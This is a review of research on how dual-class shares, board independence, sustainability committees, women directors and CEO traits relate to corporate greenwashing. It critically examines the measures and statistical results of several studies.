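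The case for letting founders keep extra votes is that transforming a company may take longer than its other shareholders will wait. *Controlling shareholders and sustainable corporate governance* argues that funds with climate-conscious clients should finance controlling shareholders through conditional dual-class shares. The founder would contribute ideas for low-carbon technology, and the funds' money would let her expand the business without giving up control. This works only if the founder cannot meet the conditions with claims alone. If the condition were a climate target, for example, someone would have to check the emissions figures.

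Other shareholders have little power to demand such checks once a founder has a majority of the votes. In the example with 190 votes, suppose shareholders propose an independent audit of the company's emissions claims. The founder votes against it, and the holders of 80 percent of the public's shares vote in favour. The proposal fails with 72 votes, or 38 percent, which makes it look unpopular. Sustainalytics' *How Unequal Shareholder Rights Influence Proxy Voting Outcomes and Corporate Governance* reports that in 2024, official results at companies with unequal votes often differed considerably from its estimates of wider shareholder opinion. It recommends that companies publish insiders' votes separately.

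Regulators, journalists and customers can still expose a founder's false claims. A founder whom the public identifies with the company may even suffer more from exposure than a hired manager would. But a founder with most of the votes can keep her job in cases where a hired manager might be fired.

### Social responsibility at dual-class companies

There is little direct evidence on whether dual-class companies greenwash more. Most of the relevant research concerns CSR performance, and it tends to support the pessimistic prediction. Cullinan, Mahoney and Thorne (2020), in *CSR Performance*, found lower CSR scores at dual-class companies than at single-class ones.

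In *Excess insider control and corporate social responsibility*, Hettler, Forst and colleagues (2021) found that American dual-class firms tended to have lower CSR performance the more insiders' control exceeded their economic stake. The link was weaker at companies with plenty of money, and companies that paid their executives more had lower CSR performance. They infer that insiders cut CSR spending to keep money available for themselves. But the association was mainly with how companies treated employees and local communities, so it is weaker evidence about environmental conduct.

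A company's age may change the relationship. *CSR performance of dual-class firms in different life cycle stages* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used data on American public companies from 1991 to 2018 and found that young dual-class companies put fewer resources into CSR than single-class ones, while mature dual-class companies performed better than their single-class counterparts. Young companies often need all their cash to grow, which would fit Hettler and colleagues' finding about money. Irresponsible dual-class companies may also be less likely to survive to maturity, in which case founders need not have become more responsible with age.

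Studies of French companies provide similar evidence about excess control, which can also arise when one company controls another through a chain of shareholdings. *Excess Control and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Boubaker, Thraya and Zouaoui, 2023) found lower CSR performance at listed companies with excess control, but not where there were other large shareholders. Brahem, Depoers and Lakhal found that family control generally went with better CSR performance, though families with excess control did less. Both results suggest that a mismatch between voting power and financial stake harms CSR performance more than concentrated ownership itself does.

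*The performance of Canadian controlled companies listed on the S&P/TSX* (2023), a report by the governance institute IGOPP, is more favourable to controlled companies. It compares controlled and widely held companies in a Canadian share index, and credits the controlled companies' long-term outlook with environmental and social benefits. However, the comparison uses ESG ratings, which do not measure greenwashing directly, and a controlling shareholder may own most of the equity and have no wedge between voting rights and equity.

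The implications of these findings for greenwashing are uncertain. Suppose founder control lowers a company's CSR performance by 0.3 standard deviations. If the company reports as much as before, its gap score rises by 0.3. But a founder who doesn't need outside investors' approval may also stop producing long sustainability reports. If disclosure fell by 0.5 standard deviations, the gap score would fall by 0.2, and the company would appear to greenwash less even though its CSR performance had worsened.

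Asset4 also counts shareholder rights towards its governance rating, so unequal votes could lower that rating and automatically raise a company's Yu score. Under the earlier assumptions about weight and spread, losing 12 governance points out of 100 would add 0.25 to the score. A more convincing study would relate the wedge between voting and cash-flow rights to selective disclosure or unreported penalties.

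### Double votes in France

France's Florange Act of 2014 automatically gave two votes to each share that an investor had held for at least two years, unless the company's shareholders voted to opt out. *The Capital Market Consequences of Tenure-Based Voting Rights* (2022) compares companies that adopted double votes by default with companies that opted out. Long-term foreign institutions reduced their holdings in the adopting companies, while insiders and families increased theirs. The adopters' environmental and social performance deteriorated, and their shares did significantly worse than those of companies that opted out.

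Shareholders could opt out, so the law did not assign companies to the two groups at random. Becht, Kamisarenka and Pajuste (2018), in *Loyalty Shares with Tenure Voting*, found that companies with one vote per share generally kept that system, except where the French state held enough shares to block the opt-out. Some of the deterioration among adopters could therefore reflect state influence. Becht and colleagues also found that the new default had no significant effect on company characteristics or valuations.

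However, *Encouraging long-term shareholders* (Belot, Ginglinger and Starks, 2023) reports that markets initially reacted negatively when companies opted out of double votes and positively when companies newly adopted them. Investors may have misjudged the later effects, or something else may have harmed the adopters afterwards.

Double votes also create a much smaller wedge than ten-vote shares. A family with 30 percent of the equity would have 60 of 130 votes, or 46 percent, if nobody else had held their shares for two years. If half of the other shares also qualified, the family would have 60 of 165 votes, or 36 percent. An adopter whose environmental performance fell could still become a greenwasher if it kept making the same claims, but the French results do not establish whether adopters' claims changed.

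### Founders as chief executives

A founder who is also chief executive has both the votes and day-to-day control over what the company says. Masulis and colleagues did not study founders separately, but identified chief executives who belonged to the controlling shareholder group. These executives accounted for 570 of the 791 yearly observations in the pay sample. Among them, each one-unit increase in the ratio went with $639,000 more annual pay, compared with $519,000 in the whole sample. This suggests that extra votes matter more when the person who benefits from a decision also helps control the company.

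This is not evidence about all founders, since a founder may run a company with only 5 percent of the votes. Heirs may also hold ten-vote shares. To separate the effect of a founder's management from that of voting control, a researcher could study founders who step down as chief executive but keep their votes. If the gap between a company's claims and its conduct narrowed after such a change, the founder's role as chief executive would be a likelier cause than the votes, unless the new chief executive had inherited a cleaner business.

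## Board independence and sustainability committees

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder have to rely on directors to check the company's claims. Independent directors should be well placed to do this, but two widely cited studies have opposite findings. Yu and colleagues found less greenwashing at companies with more independent directors, while Ghitti and colleagues found more.

In Yu and colleagues' results, a company with ten percentage points more independent directors (one extra on a board of ten) has a gap score 0.085 lower, or 0.11 standard deviations. They describe this as 0.85 percent less greenwashing for every 1 percent more independent directors, misreading the coefficient as a percentage, as they did with institutional ownership.

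### Independent directors at large American companies

Ghitti and colleagues studied the 500 largest listed American companies between 2012 and 2017. They compared how green each company appeared with evidence of what it did. They measured appearance with Refinitiv's ESG scores, reasoning that these partly reflect commitments. Refinitiv publishes a raw score and an adjusted score, which it lowers when a company is involved in a scandal.

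They measured conduct by the Green score that the magazine *Newsweek* gave each company for environmental performance, and by the environmental penalties listed in Violation Tracker, a database run by the non-profit Good Jobs First. They also measured how far Refinitiv, *Newsweek* and a third rater, S&P, disagreed about each company. The table shows how each of the six measures differs at companies with ten percentage points more independent directors.

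| Measure of greenwashing | Average | Difference with 10 points more independent directors |
|---|---|---|
| Refinitiv's adjusted score minus *Newsweek*'s score | 17.3 points | +2.2 points |
| Refinitiv's raw score minus its adjusted score | 10.4 points | +0.8 points |
| Adjusted score above the industry median, and at least one environmental penalty that year | 10% of observations | +2.2 percentage points |
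| Adjusted score above the median, and more penalties than the industry median | 8% | +2.0 percentage points |
| Adjusted score above the median, and larger total fines than the industry median | 8% | +1.9 percentage points |
| Disagreement among the three raters | 0.14 | +0.002 (not significant) |

The gap between a company's Refinitiv and *Newsweek* scores is 0.09 standard deviations larger when the share of independent directors on its board is ten percentage points higher. This estimate is nearly as large as Yu and colleagues' but in the opposite direction. It grew to about 3 points when Ghitti and colleagues controlled for the politics of the company's home state and changes in its carbon emissions.

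These results are probably less certain than they look. Each company appears about four times in the data, boards change slowly, and Ghitti and colleagues don't mention adjusting their standard errors for this. If nothing about a company changed from year to year, four observations would contain no more information than one, and the true standard errors would be about twice as large. In that extreme case, none of the six results would be statistically significant.

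Their main explanation is that independent directors want a green reputation because it helps them win seats on other boards. They did not test this, but a researcher could check whether directors at companies with large gaps later received more board appointments than similar directors elsewhere. They also suggest that insiders can make better use of private information about the company. If so, a board of outsiders may fail to notice that a claim is false.

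### How far the measures explain the disagreement

Yu and colleagues subtracted Refinitiv's rating, then called Asset4, from a disclosure score, so a higher rating meant less greenwashing. Ghitti and colleagues used the same family of ratings to measure how green a company appears, so a higher rating meant more greenwashing. Anything that raises only this rating will therefore lower greenwashing on the first measure and raise it on the second.

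Board independence may well raise the rating, because the rating includes governance. Under the earlier assumptions (governance has a weight of one-third and the rating a standard deviation of 16), a governance score about 4 points higher for every ten points of independence could explain all of Yu and colleagues' result. The same 4 points would raise Refinitiv's overall score by up to 1.3 points. *Newsweek*'s score covers only the environment, so the gap between the two scores would grow by the same amount, or up to about three-fifths of the 2.2 points that Ghitti and colleagues found.

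The governance rating explains less of the results for penalties. Suppose regulators penalise a fifth of companies each year, whatever their boards are like, and half of those penalised have above-median ratings. Then 10 percent of all companies would count as greenwashers, which matches the average in the table. If the ratings follow a bell curve, adding 1.3 points would lift about 3 percent of companies above the median. The share that counts as greenwashers would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, less than a third of the 2.2 points in the table.

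Another problem with these measures is that the adjusted score seems partly backwards, because press coverage of a company's misconduct can keep it from being counted as a greenwasher. Suppose two oil companies have raw scores of 70 in an industry with a median adjusted score of 50, and regulators fine both for similar spills. If newspapers cover only one spill and Refinitiv lowers that company's adjusted score to 45, only the other company counts as a greenwasher. Ghitti and colleagues use the adjusted score as evidence of conduct in one measure and of appearance in four others. They chose it to be cautious, since the raw score would have produced larger gaps.

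This flaw does not explain the disagreement with Yu and colleagues. The gap between Refinitiv's raw score and *Newsweek*'s score is the sum of the first two gaps in the table. The regressions have the same number of observations and the same controls, so their coefficients should add up too. With the raw score, ten points more independence would go with a gap about 3.0 points larger instead of 2.2, and the two studies would disagree even more.

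The timing of penalties could matter more. Keresztúri, Berlinger and Lublóy point out in *Environmental policy and stakeholder engagement* that Violation Tracker gives the year of a penalty but not the years of the misconduct. If a company paid a fine in 2016 for pollution that began before its independent directors arrived, the regression would still link the pollution to those directors.

Board independence also varies much less in the American sample than in Yu and colleagues' sample, which covers 47 countries and has three times the spread. On average, 85 percent of the directors in the American sample were independent, and half of the boards had between 80 and 92 percent. On a typical board of 11, that range is about nine to ten independent directors.

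Both results could therefore be correct. The first few independent directors may stop managers from making false claims, while replacing one of the last insiders may deprive the board of someone who knows what happens in the factories. A regression that let the effect of independence vary with its level could test this. But some of the wide spread in Yu and colleagues' sample comes from differences between countries, so low governance ratings in Japan and South Korea alone could make independent directors look like a protection against greenwashing.

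### Environmental damage and rising scores

Keresztúri and colleagues avoided the problem with governance ratings by using only Refinitiv's environmental score. They counted a company as a greenwasher in any year when this score rose while the company was causing serious environmental damage. The damage had to cost more than $100,000, and the company had to have accepted responsibility or been held responsible by a court or regulator. Among 1,218 large and medium-sized companies in 23 developed countries, 85 (7 percent) met this definition at least once between 2008 and 2020, including 40 percent of those in the energy industry.

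The researchers then compared each company with itself over time, using the previous year's board. Ten percentage points more independent directors was associated with a 0.13 percentage point lower chance of greenwashing in a given year. The researchers judge the size of this effect against the 7 percent of companies that ever greenwashed, but that figure covers 13 years. If each of those 85 companies greenwashed in two of the years, the yearly rate would be about 1.1 percent, and ten points more independence would correspond to a rate about an eighth lower.

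This reduction would be useful, but the evidence for it is weak. Much of the data was missing, so the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Without these estimates, the sample shrinks from 15,834 yearly observations to 4,587, and the result is far from significant. The result also loses significance when they control for events that affected all companies in the same year. When they divided the sample by size and location, the effect was significant only among large companies outside the United States, so the study does not directly contradict Ghitti and colleagues.

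Companies with more independent directors were also more likely to raise their environmental scores in years when they caused no recorded damage. A board that was ten points more independent went with a 0.9 percentage point higher chance of such a rise. These boards may have pushed for real improvements or only approved more environmental policies, which also raise the score.

### Results from Southeast Asia and China

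Monalisa, Setia-Atmaja and colleagues (2025), in *Does Greenwashing Hurt Firm Value?*, found no clear link between board independence and greenwashing in Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, the Philippines and Singapore. They used software to search companies' sustainability reports from 2017 to 2022 for 140 phrases. A sentence with one of these phrases earned 3 points if it included a sum of money, 2 if it included another quantity and 1 if it had only words. They divided each report's total by its number of sentences to get a disclosure score. To measure greenwashing, they standardised this score and a performance rating from Bloomberg or Refinitiv, then subtracted the rating from the score.

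If two companies have the same performance rating, the Southeast Asian study's method gives a higher greenwashing score to the one that publishes exact figures than to the one that makes vague statements. Huang and Huang's checklist for Chinese companies instead counts vagueness as a sign of greenwashing. Independent directors who insist on precise reporting would therefore raise a company's score in the Southeast Asian study and lower it on the Chinese checklist.

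Monalisa and colleagues calculated their score in four versions, using two raters and standardising either within each industry or across all companies. Independence had a small positive coefficient in the within-industry versions and a small negative one in the others, but none was significant. Across the four versions, the plausible effect of ten points more independence ranges from about −0.08 to +0.07 standard deviations. An effect as large as Yu and colleagues' is therefore unlikely in these countries, but a smaller one in either direction is possible.

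Ma and Ahmad, in *Do board characteristics impact greenwashing?*, report that independent directors reduced greenwashing at 587 Chinese manufacturers between 2014 and 2023. The effect is statistically significant but tiny. Their greenwashing score is the difference between Bloomberg's disclosure score and Asset4's performance score, so it has the same built-in link with governance as Yu and colleagues' score.

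| Study | Companies | Difference in greenwashing with 10 points more independent directors |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Large companies in 47 countries and territories | −0.11 standard deviations |
| Ghitti and colleagues (gap between Refinitiv and *Newsweek*) | Large American companies | +0.09 standard deviations |
| Monalisa and colleagues | Companies in five Southeast Asian countries | −0.03 to +0.01 standard deviations (not significant) |
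| Ma and Ahmad | Chinese manufacturers | −0.003 standard deviations |
| Keresztúri and colleagues | Large and medium-sized companies in 23 developed countries | 0.13 percentage points lower chance each year |

Ma and Ahmad's paper also contains errors. It gives average profitability as 0.41 but the maximum as 0.19, and some coefficients in the text differ from those in the tables. Even without these errors, the estimate would have little practical importance, because replacing a third of a board with independent directors would lower the score by only about a hundredth of a standard deviation.

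### More communication than action

*Talk or walk?*, a study of companies in 58 countries over 19 years, compared how much companies communicated about the environment with how many green practices they carried out. Ivan Miroshnychenko, one of the researchers, summarises the results in *Why boardroom composition is key to getting environmental strategy right* (IMD, 2023). Companies with larger and more independent boards tended to communicate more relative to what they practised. Companies whose chief executive also chaired the board showed the opposite pattern.

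The researchers think that independent boards want the company to appear responsible to the public, while a chief executive who chairs the board concentrates on people who benefit directly from its green practices. But communicating more than other companies is not necessarily misleading, because an independent board might insist on publishing information that managers would prefer to keep private, including bad results. A researcher would have to check what the extra communication contained to distinguish this from greenwashing.

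Larger boards do not have a consistent effect on greenwashing either. They have enough members to set up specialised committees, and it is harder for one person to dominate them. But their members may find it harder to coordinate, and each may leave the checking to others. In Ghitti and colleagues' table, each extra director is associated with a 1.5-point smaller gap between Refinitiv and *Newsweek*, and a 0.9-point larger gap between Refinitiv's own two scores. Their text reverses these signs, but their later tests support the table's result for the *Newsweek* gap. Keresztúri and colleagues found no significant effect of board size. Monalisa and colleagues found slightly more greenwashing at companies with larger boards, but only on one of their four scores and only at the 10 percent significance level.

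### Directors who owe their seats to the chief executive

A director can meet every formal test of independence and still be reluctant to challenge the chief executive, who may be a friend or may have given her a well-paid seat that she wants to keep. Researchers cannot easily observe friendship or gratitude, but they can count co-opted directors, who joined the board after the current chief executive took office. Chief executives often influence these appointments, even when a committee of independent directors formally makes them.

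Suppose a new chief executive joins a board with ten other directors, nine of them independent. Over the next eight years, seven of the nine retire, and she helps choose their independent replacements. She also persuades the board to replace its one other insider with an outsider she knows. All ten directors are now independent, but she has helped choose eight of them. In a regression on formal independence, this board would count as a stronger check on her than the one she inherited.

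Hasan, Miah and colleagues studied 570 American companies from 2013 to 2022 in *The dark side of co-opted boards* and found more greenwashing at companies with a larger share of co-opted directors. The association was stronger at profitable companies and at those with more ESG controversies, and weaker at companies with strong governance. Co-option could help explain Ghitti and colleagues' result if American chief executives often replace insiders with outsiders who are loyal to them, but that study did not measure co-option.

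Hasan and colleagues matched companies with similar measured characteristics, but this cannot remove the effect of characteristics they did not measure. Co-option also rises with a chief executive's time in office, because directors retire and are replaced. If long-serving chief executives greenwash more for some other reason, such as overconfidence after years of success, researchers may wrongly attribute the greenwashing to co-opted directors. A better test would compare companies whose chief executives had served equally long but where different numbers of directors happened to reach retirement age.

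Research on executive pay shows more clearly what can happen when a board is weak. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, found that many large American companies adopted plans to tie their chief executives' pay to long-term results but made little or no use of them. Companies with powerful chief executives were more likely to do this. In a 2001 study, they found a similar pattern in share buybacks, which companies announced but did not always carry out. Both are cases of decoupling, since shareholders could easily see the announcement but not whether the company followed through.

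A chief executive with a compliant board could likewise announce a climate target to satisfy investors and then never approve the spending needed to meet it. However, the results of *Talk or walk?* do not fit this prediction well. A chief executive who also chairs the board usually has more power over it, yet companies with this arrangement did more relative to what they communicated. They may have felt less need to impress outsiders, and so communicated less without doing any more for the environment.

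Some independent directors may have no real influence, whoever appointed them. Monalisa and colleagues suggest that some companies in Southeast Asia make token appointments to comply with governance rules. Greenwashing was still more strongly linked to lower market value at companies with more independent directors, so investors there seem to expect something of them. A company might therefore gain credibility by appointing directors who cannot check its claims, but lose more when investors discover the greenwashing.

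### What a sustainability committee needs

Many boards assign environmental matters to a smaller group of directors, often called a sustainability or CSR committee. The committee can question managers in more detail than a full board has time for, and may review environmental reports before the company publishes them. But a committee is also easy to set up and advertise, so it could be a symbolic action.

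Ma and Ahmad conclude that CSR committees are more than symbolic, because Chinese manufacturers with a committee had lower greenwashing scores. In their main estimates the difference ranges from 0.007 to 0.038, or at most 0.03 standard deviations. Having a committee may also count in a company's favor in Asset4, which would lower its greenwashing score automatically. The committee data also contain an error. The variable is 1 for companies with a committee and 0 for those without, and its mean is 0.457, so its standard deviation should be about 0.50. Ma and Ahmad report 0.672, which is impossible for such a variable. Their study is therefore weak evidence that committees reduce greenwashing.

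They also report that independent directors reduce greenwashing more at companies with a sustainability committee. According to their table, a ten-point increase in board independence lowers the greenwashing score by 0.004 at companies without a committee and by 0.005 at companies with one, both of which are negligible effects.

Researchers who record only whether a committee exists could miss large differences between committees. The average effect would be a reduction of 0.1 standard deviations if one in five committees reduced greenwashing by half a standard deviation and the rest did nothing, or if every committee reduced it by 0.1. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to know how each committee works, including whether it has the expertise, information and authority to challenge a claim.

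Expertise matters because managers can easily mislead directors who don't understand sustainability. Helle Bank Jorgensen, who advises boards on the subject, recommends putting competent people on the committees that oversee it, according to IMD. This is sensible advice but not a research finding. The expertise also has to suit the company. A climate scientist might spot an unrealistic emissions target but know too little about diesel engines to question Volkswagen's engineers.

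Even expert committee members need information from sources other than the managers whose claims they check. Volkswagen's cars passed the official emissions test, so a committee that read only the test results would have found nothing wrong. To detect the cheating, it would have needed its own measurements from cars on the road or a private way for engineers to report it.

A committee that discovers a problem also needs the authority to act on it. Volkswagen employees gave regulators innocent explanations for more than a year after researchers published the discrepancy in the cars' emissions. During that time, a committee with its own budget could have ordered new tests, and one with power over advertising could have suspended the "clean diesel" claims. A committee that needed the chief executive's permission would have depended on the person it was supposed to check.

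Researchers could use committees' published terms of reference to record whether a committee approves environmental claims before publication, whether it can hire outside testers and who chooses its members. They could then compare the same company's claims and conduct before and after its committee gained one of these powers. A committee may never use its powers, so cases in which it delayed a report or made managers withdraw a claim would be stronger evidence.

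## Board gender diversity

Boards with women directors often have sustainability committees too. In the CAC 40, France's main share index, women hold 46 percent of board seats but 75 percent of the seats on corporate social responsibility (CSR) committees, and they chair 93 percent of those committees, according to the recruitment firm Russell Reynolds. If companies like these greenwash less, it is hard to tell whether the committee or the women on it are the reason.

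### How women directors could affect greenwashing

One proposed mechanism is closer monitoring. Ghitti and colleagues cite Adams and Ferreira (2009) as finding that boards with more women put more effort into monitoring. Women directors also tend to have different backgrounds. Ahern and Dittmar (2012) found that they were less likely than men to be company insiders, and that newly appointed women were younger, better educated and less likely to have been chief executives. A director who has never run a company may question a claim that a former chief executive would accept as ordinary advertising.

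Post and colleagues (2015) argue that women are better able to form alliances on environmental matters with stakeholders, the people outside management whom a company's conduct affects. Another possibility is that any newcomer can unsettle directors who have worked together for years and stopped questioning each other. In that case, a man from outside the group might have the same effect as a woman.

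Ghitti and colleagues expected companies with more women directors to greenwash more. They cite Tonetto (2022), who found that American companies with more women directors had lower sustainability performance, and attributed this to the women sitting on so many boards that they had little time for each.

The link could also arise without any influence from the directors. A company that worries about its public image has reason both to appoint women and to publish a long sustainability report. If such companies don't change their conduct, researchers will find more greenwashing at companies with more women directors. *Talk or walk?*, the study of companies in 58 countries, fits this explanation. According to IMD, it found that companies with more gender-diverse boards communicated more about the environment relative to what they practised, and the researchers think these boards wanted to appear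 green.

### Lower performance and less greenwashing in Europe

Cotugno, Ferilli and Palmieri (2026), in *Does Board Gender Diversity Make Firms Less Greenwashed?*, compared 158 listed European companies with themselves over time, using 1,300 yearly observations from 2013 to 2022. They measured greenwashing as Bloomberg's environmental score, which they treated as the performance outsiders would expect, minus Refinitiv's environmental score, their measure of actual performance. Appointing women can automatically lower the Yu score but not this measure, because both of its component scores are purely environmental.

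When a company had ten percentage points more women on its board, its performance score was 1.05 points lower and its greenwashing score was 1.76 points lower. Both scores can be lower if the company also claimed less. Suppose it starts with a Bloomberg score of 60 for its claims and a Refinitiv score of 50 for its performance, a gap of 10. If the Bloomberg score falls by 2.81 points to 57.19 and the Refinitiv score falls by 1.05 points to 48.95, the gap shrinks by 1.76 points to 8.24.

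Cotugno and colleagues suggest that women directors insist on realistic reporting, which makes a company's environmental performance look worse than before. This is plausible, because raters rely heavily on what companies publish. But if exaggeration had been raising the Refinitiv score, neither that score nor the gap calculated from it measured conduct well.

The estimates also raise doubts about which score the researchers subtracted from which. The table shows the results from their regressions with controls.

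| One unit more of | Environmental performance | Greenwashing |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of the board (percentage points) | −0.092 | −0.181 |
| Social score | 0.530 | 0.530 |
| Governance score | −0.243 | −0.242 |
| Company size (logarithm) | −2.794 | −2.838 |
| Probability of default | −0.432 | −0.437 |

Apart from the women's share, each of the four characteristics in the table has almost the same coefficient in both columns. If the researchers calculated greenwashing as Bloomberg's score minus Refinitiv's, Bloomberg's score must change about twice as much as Refinitiv's with each of the four, which would be a strange coincidence. A simpler explanation is that they subtracted the scores in the opposite order and that Bloomberg's score barely changes with these characteristics. A women's share ten percentage points higher would then be associated with a Refinitiv score 0.9 points lower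 and a Bloomberg score 0.9 points higher, so greenwashing, measured as Bloomberg's score minus Refinitiv's, would be 1.8 points higher.

Two of the study's additional checks reinforce this doubt. One adjusts for correlated errors. The other predicts the share of women on a board from national figures, such as the share of women in parliament, and then relates this prediction to greenwashing. The coefficients on size, debt and default risk have opposite signs in the two checks but nearly the same magnitude (for size, −5.93 and 6.06), as would happen if the researchers had reversed the greenwashing measure in one of them. If so, one of the two results would associate more women directors with more greenwashing, because the coefficient on women directors is negative in both. The study is therefore weak evidence in either direction until someone recalculates the measure.

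### American and Chinese results

In Ghitti and colleagues' study of large American companies, those with a higher share of women directors showed more greenwashing on all six measures, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. When the share of women on the board was ten percentage points higher, the gap between Refinitiv's raw and adjusted scores was 1.5 points larger, and disagreement among the three raters was 0.008 higher, or about 6 percent of its average.

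Neither of these measures compares a company's claims directly with its pollution. The first partly reflects press coverage of scandals, and the second could rise because Refinitiv, unlike *Newsweek*, takes diversity into account. The three measures based on environmental penalties reflect companies' conduct more closely, and none was significantly linked to the share of women directors. A ten-point higher share of women was associated with a 0.5-point larger gap between the Refinitiv and *Newsweek* scores, but this estimate was not significant either, and it became slightly negative when the researchers added controls for state politics and changes in carbon emissions.

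Ma and Ahmad found less greenwashing at Chinese manufacturers with more women directors, but the difference is negligible. Their two estimates are −0.015 and −0.033, with the women's share measured from 0 to 1. Raising that share from zero to 30 percent, the highest in their sample, would lower the greenwashing score by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation.

Without controls, the correlation between women's share of board seats and greenwashing in their data was −0.27. This corresponds to a coefficient of about −2.5, over 70 times the size of either estimate. Almost all of the correlation therefore seems to come from other differences between companies with many women directors and those with few.

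Ma and Ahmad also cite Eliwa and colleagues, who studied companies in 29 countries and found less decoupling between ESG reporting and performance where boards had more women. The broad sample makes a chance result less likely, but companies choose their own directors, so those that decouple less may also be more likely to appoint women.

### Quotas and board renewal

A quota helps with this problem because it forces companies to appoint women whether or not they care about their image. After France passed a quota law in 2011, for example, researchers could compare companies that had to appoint several women with companies that already met the quota.

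In *Renewable Governance*, Dyck, Lins and colleagues (2023) used changes of this kind to study 3,293 companies from 41 countries. They argue that investors who want a company to become greener need a way to renew its board's thinking. They examined the arrival of a woman director and the adoption of majority voting, under which a director needs more than half of the votes cast to win a seat. The following estimates come from a working-paper version (Dyck, Lins and colleagues, 2020) and are based on data up to 2015.

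| Change at the company | Difference in environmental performance |
|---|---|
| One more traditional feature of good governance, such as a mostly independent board | 2 to 3% higher |
| Majority voting for directors | 7 to 9% higher |
| A woman joins the board | 11 to 15% higher |
| One or more women join the board, in countries with a quota or outside pressure | 5 to 16% higher |

The last row is the most informative because these companies had less choice about appointing women. The result suggests that concern for their image does not explain the whole link with environmental performance. The link remained when the researchers controlled for characteristics such as directors' age, education and experience as chief executives. It also held at family-controlled companies, where majority voting made no difference, presumably because the family had enough votes to choose the directors.

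In his *Discussion of “Renewable Governance”*, which responds to an earlier draft of that paper, Giroud suggested that board renewal might matter only because it brings in younger and female directors who care more about the environment. If so, renewal would stop mattering once boards had changed. He also asked for tests of whether the affected companies were already improving faster than the others before the new rules.

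His objection to the performance measure matters most for greenwashing. Companies can manipulate ratings, so he recommended also using carbon emissions and toxic release volumes. Dyck and colleagues built their measure from 70 items in the Asset4 database, covering emission reduction, resource use and product innovation. Some items measure results, such as whether greenhouse gas emissions relative to sales are below the industry median. But they describe Asset4 as evaluating companies' environmental commitments, so other items may record only policies or targets.

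A few new policies could produce the reported increase of 11 to 15 percent. If the 70 items are split evenly among the three areas, each adds about 1.4 points to a score out of 100. A company that starts at 40 would need 4.4 to 6 more points, or about three or four more items. It could earn these by cutting pollution or by adopting policies that it never carries out, which would be a form of decoupling.

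Ginglinger and Gentet-Raskopf (2023) studied the French quota and found that women directors improved companies' environmental and social performance. Companies also became more likely to create an environmental and social committee after the law. However, an earlier version of the study, *Are women directors inherently ESG friendly?* (Ginglinger and Raskopf, 2020), found that these committees did not improve ESG performance by themselves. The women directors therefore seem to have contributed more to the improvement than the committees did.

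These quota and renewal studies all measure performance, but none measures disclosure or the gap between disclosure and performance. They provide better evidence that women directors have some effect on a company than the greenwashing regressions do, but they do not establish that the company's claims become more accurate.

### Whether it takes three women

According to critical mass theory, which researchers trace to the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter (1977), women influence a group only once there are enough of them. Colleagues may treat a lone woman as a token and ignore her objections, but three women can support each other. Ghitti and colleagues cite Post and colleagues (2011), who found that companies with three or more women directors had better environmental scores.

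That finding could arise even if the third woman had no more effect than the first or second. If each woman director raised a company's score by 2 points, companies with one, two and three women would score 2, 4 and 6 points higher than companies with none. If there were a threshold at three, the differences would be 0, 0 and 6. Researchers therefore need a separate estimate for each number of women. They also need to control for board size, because large boards have more room for three women and usually belong to large companies.

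The three studies that relate women directors to greenwashing scores used the percentage of women and assumed that each extra percentage point has the same effect. The average American board in Ghitti and colleagues' sample had 11 members, of whom about two, or 20 percent, were women. The highest share in Ma and Ahmad's data, 30 percent, is equivalent to three women on a board of ten. If the theory is right, most of these boards were below the threshold, which could explain why the estimated effects were weak or inconsistent.

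*Renewable Governance* gives some reason to doubt a strict threshold, since companies' environmental performance was higher after they appointed a woman director. But some of these companies had several women directors or later appointed several, especially under quotas, so the estimate may combine a small effect from the first woman with a larger one from the third.

France can no longer provide a good test, because women hold an average of 46.8 percent of board seats at companies in the SBF 120 share index, according to Glass Lewis' *Update on the State of Gender Diversity Within French Boards*. Other European countries are more promising, because a European Union directive required listed companies to fill at least 40 percent of non-executive seats, or 33 percent of all board seats, with women by June 2026. As a result, some boards will have gone from one or two women to three or more.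 Researchers could compare these companies' emissions and published claims before and after the change, which would test both the effect on greenwashing and the threshold of three women.

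## Chief executives' narcissism and overconfidence

The chief executive usually has more influence than the directors over what a company says and does. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, attribute about 30 percent of the variation in companies' CSR to the chief executive. That figure covers all of the chief executive's characteristics, including education and political views, so any single trait can explain only part of it. Researchers who test upper echelons theory have paid particular attention to narcissism and overconfidence.

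### Needing admiration and trusting one's own judgement

Narcissistic and overconfident people both think very highly of themselves. *The differential effects of CEO narcissism and hubris on corporate social responsibility* (Tang, Mack and Chen, 2018) distinguishes them by whether they need other people to agree. A narcissist needs constant attention and praise to maintain an inflated self-image. An overconfident person, whom Tang and colleagues call hubristic, overestimates her ability, her control over events or her chance of success, and cares much less what others think.

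Narcissism and overconfidence should affect corporate social responsibility (CSR) differently. CSR can bring a chief executive flattering press coverage long before it brings the company any profit, which makes it attractive to a narcissist. An overconfident chief executive believes she can succeed without the goodwill of campaigners, customers or employees, so she has less reason to spend money on CSR to win it.

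The predictions for greenwashing are less clear. In the earlier founder example, greenwashing cost the company $500,000 on average, because a green image was worth $1 million and the expected cost of exposure was $1.5 million. A hired chief executive with 1 percent of the shares would bear only $5,000 of that loss. A narcissist could easily value the praise at more than $5,000, though she might still decide against greenwashing for fear of losing her job.

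An overconfident chief executive may underestimate the risk. Suppose the $1.5 million reflects a 15 percent chance of losing $10 million. If she puts the chance at 5 percent, she will expect greenwashing to earn the company $500,000. But if she also thinks the company hardly needs a green image, and values that image at only $200,000, she will see no point in greenwashing. She may also greenwash without meaning to, by promising a cut in emissions that she wrongly expects to achieve.

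### Signs of narcissism

Few heads of large companies would complete a personality test for researchers, so researchers look for outward signs of narcissism. Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007) developed the best-known index. It combines how prominent the chief executive's photograph is in the annual report, how prominent she is in press releases, how often she says "I" rather than "we", and how her cash pay and non-cash pay each compare with those of the company's other top executives. Researchers standardise each item and take the average.

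Each item in a narcissism index could reflect something other than narcissism. The communications department may have chosen the photograph, and high relative pay may show only that the chief executive has power over the board. *CEO power and corporate social responsibility decoupling*, a study of American firms from 2002 to 2017, found more decoupling at firms with powerful chief executives, so an index that includes pay could link narcissism to greenwashing even if power were the real cause. Photographs and press releases cause a similar problem, since a company that heavily promotes its chief executive may also heavily promote its environmental record.

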